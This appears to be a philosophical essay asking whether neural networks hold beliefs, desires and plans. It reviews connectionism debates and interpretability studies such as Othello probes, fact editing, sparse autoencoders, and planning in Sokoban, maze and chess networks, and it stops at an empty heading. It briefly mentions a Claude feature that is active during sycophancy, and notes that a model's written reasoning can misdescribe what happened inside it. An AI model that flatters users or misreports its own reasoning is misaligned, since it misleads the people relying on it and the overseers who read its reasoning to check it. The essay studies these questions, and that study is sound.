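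The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without locating them in the brain. As Stich describes the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second did not, however the brain stores them.

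Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau in fact reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test wrongly implies that the train belief was not the cause. Stich thinks such cases are common, and Alice's is another. But the problem arises because another belief could have produced the same result, and it would arise just as much for a person whose beliefs were stored as separate sentences. Clark's test still gives the right result for the emergency call.

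The most important suggestion was that networks might store propositions separately in some code that a casual look would miss. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody would see the sentence by inspecting those addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase it and leave other sentences untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critics.

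Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994) presents a small network as a counterexample to the claim that distributed networks cannot hold separate beliefs. Egan describes it as a distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The example works only if the parts that act separately are themselves distributed, which is open to dispute. The network was also purpose-built, so it provides little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

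### Whether folk psychology requires separate parts

Egan thinks the argument fails even if nobody ever finds a hidden code. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because a network has no separate part for each proposition, no proposition's representation causes anything. Egan objects that a state can be spread out and still be a cause. Molecular geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The chemical structure that makes up the gene is probably not a unit in any law of biochemistry, but nobody infers that the gene does nothing. The gene is a distinct item in genetics but not in biochemistry, and beliefs could likewise be distinct items in psychology without being distinct in a network's weights.

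Egan, who calls her view minimalism, thinks everyday psychology assumes very little about people's inner workings. It treats beliefs as inner states with content that help to cause behaviour, and leaves open how the brain realises them. Children use the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, without any sign of having views about mental architecture. Egan does allow that we could discover that a creature has no beliefs. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behaviour very well from its apparent beliefs, but those beliefs would not be its own.

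Bogdan presents a similar point as a dilemma in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. If people who talk of beliefs are committed only to some machinery implementing those beliefs, no discovery about networks can prove them wrong, because a network might be that machinery. If they are committed to the machinery having separate parts, a discovery could prove them wrong, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that they are committed to this.

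Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, stops looking for an inner item that corresponds to a belief. He argues that a single network that sorts objects into mines and rocks is too limited to believe anything. A much richer system, with many networks and a wide range of skills, could know what a mine is even if each network handled only an odd fragment of the task. On his view, belief is a pattern in behaviour, and calling the system a believer describes what the whole system can do. Stich also lost confidence in the original argument. He came to think that even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, it does not follow that there are none, just as Ptolemy's mistakes did not show that there were no planets.

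The comparison with genes shows that something can be spread out and still have effects, but it doesn't by itself show what made Alice act. Geneticists can give evidence that a gene causes a disease by comparing people with and without the gene. Similarly, to say which of two stored facts produced a network's answer, researchers need a way to change one of them and see what happens. They had no way to do this for Network A, but they can do it to some extent for today's networks.

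### Directions in a network's activity

Suppose that two neurons respond both to dogs and to cars. This is the sort of case that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite as a sign that networks are uninterpretable. Let $d$ be how strongly "dog" is present and $c$ how strongly "car" is, and let the activities of the neurons be

$$n_1 = d + c, \qquad n_2 = d - c$$

Half the sum of the two activities is exactly $d$, and half the difference is exactly $c$. The two values can therefore be recovered separately, even though each is spread over both neurons and neither neuron stands for "dog" on its own. If the two activities are plotted as the coordinates of a point, "dog" is one diagonal direction and "car" is the other.

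A network can also hold more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −½ for each of the others. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present together at strength 1, they interfere, and the measurement for each is only ½. The scheme therefore works when few features are active at once.

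Superposition weakens the argument in two places. First, a direction in a network's activity can be meaningful even when no single unit is, so a network can meet the condition that no unit is a symbol and still have separate, meaningful states. Second, a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of many features and so carry many contents at once. The kangaroo example remains a problem, because directions in activity last only as long as the activity, and a lasting belief would have to be in the weights. Egan sees no reason why lasting beliefs and active ones must have the same kind of account, and notes that theories of sentence-like storage have not given one either.

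Researchers have also found separation on a larger scale. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons language models use in 46 tasks. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that draw on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that draw on different networks, such as language and reasoning about the physical world. Because this modularity is by kind of task, it would not separate Clouseau's belief about the hotel from his belief about the train.

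### What probes read

To find out whether activity carries some piece of information, researchers train a probe on many recorded activations, each labelled with the right answer. The best-known case is a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without a description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Li and colleagues' probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

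A probe might pick up information that the model ignores, so researchers changed the model's internal activity to test whether it used the information. Chalmers describes how they altered a pattern that the probe read as "black tile on e4" until it read as "white tile on e4". The model then made moves that suited a board with a white tile there. The altered state has the content of one proposition, and changing it changes the model's behaviour, which is much of what Ramsey and colleagues asked for.

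Chalmers also cites a study of a model that was given short texts about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". Probes could recover from the model's activity whether the chest contained the key. Like Henry, the model got a key's location from a sentence, with no retraining. But the information was in its activity rather than its weights, so it corresponds to something Henry has in mind at the moment, not to what he still knows when asleep.

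Othello boards and toy worlds are small. A more ambitious project looks for a single direction that separates the statements a language model treats as true from those it treats as false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review its ups and downs. An early probe, which its makers had trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why: there are two directions, a general one for truth and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In a simplified form, the activity for a statement is

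$$a = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are the two directions. If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1, and the probe learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. On a negated statement, it then reads

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\bigl(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\bigr)$$

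If the two directions are equally strong, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe labels every true negated statement as false and every false one as true. A probe can therefore classify its training examples almost perfectly without measuring truth.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions, beyond a good score, for calling a network's state a belief. As Friedman and Duede summarise them, the state should generally be accurate where one would expect the system to be right, cohere with related states, work in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede think that recent results give some support for accuracy and for uniformity across subjects. They report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether such states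 guide what the system does.

Friedman and Duede also worry that a probe that seems to detect whether a statement is true may be detecting whether experts widely believe it, since the same statements would usually get the same label. Even a state that guides behaviour may be acceptance instead of belief. A barrister, for example, can take her client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief follows the evidence. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch the system's behaviour, and current probes are too coarse for that. This is a good objection to calling such states beliefs, but it is less useful to someone defending step 2, because everyday psychology also uses acceptance to explain action.

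### Changing one fact

Facts in the weights are the closer parallel to Henry's forgotten keys. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for one such fact in GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They first corrupted the activity produced by the words "The Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activity at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The last layer before the output mattered most, as one would expect, followed by a certain layer in the middle.

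Researchers can then adjust the weights of that middle layer until the model outputs "Rome". The edit also changes related outputs, so that the model's advice for people who want to see the Eiffel Tower is to fly to Rome. Changing only a memorised string of words would be very unlikely to affect this advice.

In other respects, the edit does not behave like a change of belief. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not answer "The Eiffel Tower". A belief would involve concepts, but the method is sensitive to words, and the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Egan's remark about the unplugged phone helps explain the problem. Nobody can change exactly one belief, because some others depend on it. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also believe that Rome has a famous tower. So a clean edit has to change everything that follows directly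 from the new fact and leave the rest alone. An edit that also changed where the model places the Colosseum would fail as badly as one that changed only a single sentence.

The Eiffel Tower result still counts against treating large language models as bigger versions of Network A. Researchers can intervene at a particular place in the model to change one arbitrary fact, and the effects reach beyond the sentence they used. But they seem to be changing something closer to a habit of moving from one name to another than a belief that a tower is in a city. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about how models connect such facts. They draw on a range of findings about what happens inside language models to argue that the models develop structures that work like one kind of understanding, seeing connections.

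### From concepts to a log of thoughts

Probes and edits both need a researcher to choose the proposition in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small extra network that takes in a language model's activity $x$ and learns to rebuild it as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and each $f_i$ is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current activity. Training forces nearly all the strengths to be zero at any moment. In the example Chalmers discusses, researchers at Anthropic applied an autoencoder with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about a hundred units were active at a time.

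One unit responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Other bridges can also activate this unit. Other units correspond to Rwanda, neuroscience or Rosalind Franklin. The set of units is incomplete, as just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have one. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting.

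Even a complete list of active concepts would not be a list of beliefs. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A list of concepts leaves out how they combine into a proposition, and whether the system believes that proposition or has it as a goal. Some units may not stand for concepts at all. A unit for sycophancy is active when Claude is being sycophantic, but people can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

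Researchers have made some progress on detecting how a model combines concepts. Feng and colleagues, whom Chalmers also discusses, trained one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name and country belong together. Concepts that belong together share values in a particular part of the activity space. Together, the probes can recover "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just a list of the names and countries in the story. The method works for simple relations that the researchers have specified beforehand.

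Chalmers calls the larger aim "propositional interpretability" and its central challenge "thought logging". A thought log would be a running record of an AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a probability of 0.8 assigned to winning if the program moves its queen to f8, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, such as that either the first thing is true or pigs can fly. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or the most significant ones.

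Existing methods do only part of thought logging. Autoencoders can log features that nobody anticipated, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. Probes can log propositions, but only ones chosen in advance, and training them requires examples already known to be true or false, which are easy to get for Othello and hard to get for the real world. Neither method can yet log much about goals or probabilities. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and may mention goals, but it can misdescribe or omit what happened inside the model. Chalmers concluded in 2025 that no broad and reliable techniques existed, and he expected the work to take decades.

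He also describes an extension, reason logging, which would bear directly on Ramsey and colleagues' argument. Besides listing attitudes, the log would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in producing it. In Clouseau's case, it would show whether his belief that the butler is lying came from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. Changing one square of the Othello network's represented board comes close to establishing such a link, from a single represented fact to a move. To show what the move was for, researchers would also have to find goals or plans.

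## What has been found inside trained game-playing networks

Step 2 of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is the claim that a trained policy contains nothing that works like a belief, a desire or a plan. This claim is mainly about systems that act, but much of the evidence from probes and edits comes from language models, which may have picked up the pattern of human thinking from the human-written text they were trained on. Networks that only play board games and puzzles give a cleaner test because they learn no language, so a plan found inside one can't have come from human writing.

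### A box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. "Model-free" means that the network's designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search program like AlphaGo's.

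The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, as an eight-by-eight grid with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves. Networks of this design were already known to solve more levels when given extra ticks before moving. This suggests planning, but many learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

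Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for such sequences, they trained probes to read two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: the four directions and "never". These values can't be read off the board because they depend on what the network does later, so the researchers had to let it finish each level before labelling the earlier moments.

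Each probe used only 160 weights to turn the 32 numbers for one square into a score for each of the five values. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 played levels and tested them on another 1,000. Probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so the successful ones weren't just computing the moves themselves. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, so the network apparently stores its information about a square at the matching place in its memory.

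When the probes' readings are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. Several routes grow at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, they changed which target a box was heading for. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

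### Writing in a different plan

A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the arrows to test whether the network's moves would change to match, as others had done with tiles in the Othello network.

They built levels with a short way and a long way of doing the same thing. In 200 of them the player could take either of two paths to the boxes, and in another 200 a box could take either of two routes to a target. Left alone, the network chose the short way. The researchers then altered its memory for particular squares:

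$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for value $k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short way, and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long way began. An attempt counted as a success only if the network went on to solve the level by the long way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size.

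| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well on the player's path, though their results varied enormously between probes. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can turn the network away from it. The gap between the rows is therefore more informative than the high percentages, and the clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, 80.6% against 4.1%. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to suit the new route.

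Like the tiles in the Othello network, the arrows come close to the separate, meaningful states that Ramsey and colleagues asked for. Over the first 50 million moves of training, probes began to detect the arrows as the network began to benefit from extra ticks, which suggests that the two are linked.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps in advance. They also showed that the network sometimes moves the player in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and that training encourages this.

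Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced, without probes, how the network builds the plan (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found 59 that represent routes. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous moment, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

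Some of the network's filters switch on the squares next to boxes and targets. Others copy that activity one square further in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner. A wall produces negative activity, which the same filters pass back along the route, erasing the route until an alternative can grow from an earlier turning. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes part, and only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account of dead ends by forcing the activity at a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall.

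Their account also explains why the network, which had trained on boards ten squares wide, failed on much larger ones. It failed because its routes faded before they reached anything. Strengthening the relevant filters let it solve a level 40 squares wide. Four other networks that started training from different random numbers developed the same mechanism.

The network normally chooses short routes because they connect to the target sooner as it builds them. Activity in the route channels doesn't track length, even though every move cost 0.1 points in training. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network off with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. "It took that way because it was shorter" would therefore have been a natural but wrong explanation of its earlier behaviour.

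Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including how it decides when to leave one box for another and why a tiny change to the shape of an obstacle can alter its plan. Even so, step 2 is false of this network as far as plans are concerned, because it has states that represent future actions, drops those that lead nowhere, and acts on the rest.

### Cheese in the wrong place

The maze network shows that beliefs and desires are harder to find than plans. Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those eleven with activity recorded in a different maze. Over 200 mazes, this changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in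 the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by carrying the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also made a smaller change, setting a single number out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

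Mini and colleagues call these states representations of goals, but putting a false position into the cheese channels looks more like changing a belief than a desire. A person goes to the kitchen for cheese because they want cheese and believe there is some there, and changing either state can send them elsewhere. Another of their experiments also suggests that the states are more like beliefs. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if there were none. Adding the difference had no effect. This lack of effect would be odd if the difference measured how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, but it makes sense if the difference marks the presence of cheese, which the network has already registered.

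They had more success in attracting the mouse to the top-right corner. They got a similar difference by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right corner was higher up. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Again, this may have changed where the corner seemed to be as much as how attractive it was. None of these experiments isolates a state that makes cheese or corners worth reaching. That part of a desire's role may be spread through the rest of the network.

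### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the search removed. The network has 109 million parameters, takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It learned from records of searches by an earlier version of the program, so, like Gato, it was trained by imitation rather than by rewards for its own play.

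In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. To find the knight move without searching, the network would have to take account of the rook move two turns later. To test whether it does, they ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example one with an extra piece. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the right move fell.

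The square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) mattered far more than it would if the network only used features of the present position. Corrupting that square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Corrupting the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

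Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network doesn't, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead behaviour varies a great deal with the position.

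This weakens a fallback argument for step 2, that a network which merely copies recorded actions needs nothing like a plan. Leela's network learned to look ahead by copying, though it copied the output of a search. Training on the actions of Gato's teachers may have been less likely to produce anything similar.

However, a network can find a good move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would make if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. These puzzles showed all the signs of look-ahead, though somewhat more weakly than the solved puzzles. But 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce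 its bias towards safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network also contains a part that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, that part rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. In a person, we might call this acting against one's better judgement. The training target would have put about 93% of its weight on the right move, so it did not cause the failure either. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a preference for safe play, sensible in most games, carries over to positions where it does harm. Predictions of the network's move based on its look-ahead would have been wrong thousands of times.

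### Concepts that people did not have

Researchers in these studies mostly looked for things they could already name, such as routes, cheese and next moves. A network might also rely on concepts that no human player has. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in another strong chess network, with 270 million parameters. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50% to 65% in deeper layers.

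Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how they used mathematical optimisation to find directions in the program's internal activity that represent concepts. They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters by showing them positions that illustrate each one and the moves AlphaZero chose. All four got better at solving such positions.

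Four players are too few to show how much a typical expert would gain. But the result counts against step 4, which holds that people have no usable explanation of a network's actions. The grandmasters did not need to follow any parameters or refer to AlphaZero's beliefs and desires.

### What a belief or a desire would add

Betty's belief that the road is icy affects how she drives, whether she walks to the shops and what she tells her neighbour. An arrow in the Sokoban network is used only to get boxes onto targets. The network's information about routes could not be used to keep boxes off the targets instead, because the network has no input through which anyone could give it another goal. In this respect, its states fall short of even a child's simplest beliefs.

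People also revise beliefs on evidence. Bush and colleagues include examples in which walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level and the network changes its plan in response, which is a form of revision. But the network sees the entire board at every move, so it never has to remember a box that has gone out of sight, infer where one must be, or weigh a doubtful report against what it can see. Henry's belief about his keys, by contrast, has to last while the refrigerator door is shut.

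The evidence on means and ends is more encouraging. A person who wants to reach the station and finds the road closed will look for another road, which shows that the station is the end and the road only a means. When a route to a target fails, the Sokoban network likewise finds another to the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe it as a trained system that pursues goals by internal reasoning. This seems fair if a goal is whatever the plans are built to reach. But a person can also give up an end that requires too much sacrifice, or pursue one end for the sake of another, and nobody has found anything in these networks that would let them do either with their targets.

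### Whether a capable agent must have a model of the world

These networks may not use the same information for many purposes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about what a more versatile agent would have to contain. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a single state to reach or a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the series. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

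Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, the estimate is accurate to within 0.1 if the agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 51, and to within about 0.14 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate.

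The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose it can succeed by getting a door to open at most three times in ten pushes, or by getting it to open more than three times. Its choice gives some indication of how often it "expects" the door to open, and changing the three to a four or a five narrows the answer down. A longer series of pushes gives a more precise estimate.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that each can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change. They also assume that the agent always sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and is competent at goals with more than one step. They prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even perfect behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and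 five actions, their method still recovered a good model on average from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the competence condition can probably be relaxed.

The theorem does not apply to the maze or Sokoban networks, which take no goals as input. Gato takes something like a goal in its prompt, but doing well on many of 604 separate tasks doesn't show that it can handle long chains of unfamiliar goals. The theorem is more relevant to the "sophisticated descendants" that worry Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. If those systems can pursue almost any goal in their environment, their behaviour must contain accurate information about how that environment works.

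"Contain" has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the probabilities from the table, but nothing inside it would stand for the door or its chance of opening. Being able to recover them may be enough for someone who thinks, like Clark, that belief is a pattern in behaviour, but anyone looking for an inner state that produces the behaviour still has to examine the inside of the network.

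### Several mechanisms for one network

Looking inside a network may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so they could check every candidate explanation. One task was "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. For example, a program can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether only the first is 1 and then whether only the second is.

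In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found many parts that each reproduced the network's whole behaviour perfectly, and each part could be interpreted in several ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states and comparing the effects with those of the corresponding changes to each algorithm. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each at more than one place in the network. The competing accounts therefore predicted the same outputs but described different steps between input and output.

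Nobody can check every possible account of a network as large as the Sokoban player, so other accounts may fit equally well. But experiments can still show that one account is better than another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had given weight to some channels that were merely correlated with the plan. When they used such probes to make the network choose a different step, they succeeded in 20.7% of cases for the player's movement and 82.5% for the boxes'. With the channels they had identified, they succeeded in 53.2% and 86.3%. Their account also covers what happens on much larger boards, which an account that only matched the network's ordinary behaviour might get wrong.

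Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for reasons explanations than for the claim that the network plans. Researchers can reject step 2 for plans if every good account of the network includes states that work like a plan. But to explain why Alice went to the office, they have to know which of her two desires she acted on. If two accounts of a network pass every available test and trace its output to different intermediate states, researchers can't say which of those states it acted on. Méloux and colleagues discuss settling for explanations that allow people to predict and control a network, whether or not they are unique. The decoded Sokoban plans do well by that standard, which is enough for someone who only wants to know where the box will go next.

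## Beliefs and goals read from behaviour

Some philosophers think that once we can predict what a system will do, there is nothing more to learn about it. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever is inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals.

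If interpretationism is right, step 2 of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is a claim about prediction. Denying that Gato has anything like beliefs means saying that treating it as rational doesn't help anyone predict it. They then couldn't cite the lack of beliefs as a reason to expect unpredictability, because they would have to know how predictable a network is before they could say whether it has beliefs.

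### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gives the best-known version of the view in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. For example, almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and predicting what the clock will do then requires the physical stance.

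A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The predictor assumes by default that the system believes the truths that matter to it, and attributes a false belief or a strange desire only with a special explanation. The predictions are often rough. In chess, the intentional stance may not pick out a single move, but it can narrow a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

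Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every movement of a human body without mentioning beliefs. If belief depends on the success of a strategy that the Martians don't need, people seem to be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers.

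Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who knows only physics. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every vehicle the car might have hit on the way. If the traffic had been different, the Martian would have needed a new calculation, but the human's prediction would still have been right. Dennett concludes that the Martian misses a real pattern. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

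### Patterns and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more precise test for whether a pattern is real. It is real if some description of the data is shorter than one that lists every data point, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. His example is a frame of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, that form five black bars on a white background, with random errors added. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead say "five bars" and list the dots that are wrong. An efficient list takes about 70 bits if nine dots are wrong and about 725 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes almost 900, so mentioning the bars saves nothing.

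Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both get rich. Brown is right more often, but Jones can make more bets in the same time. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the true pattern.

Dennett uses the Game of Life to get from dots to beliefs. The game is a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. A large enough arrangement of squares can work as a general-purpose computer, so it can play chess. Someone who knows only the rule can predict the arrangement perfectly by working out trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knows that it is playing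 chess can predict what it will do by working out White's best move. That prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray squares may drift in and break it, but it takes far less work. Dennett had made the same point about ordinary chess computers in *Intentional Systems* (1971). People seldom take the physical stance towards one, predicting its behaviour from its physical state, unless something has stopped it working, such as being unplugged.

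The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that the pattern in behaviour may come from many small details that selection has shaped. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but nobody expects to find them written in the wing. So he does not need propositional modularity, the separate belief-states that Ramsey and colleagues looked for in their small networks.

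### Lecterns, thermostats and lookup tables

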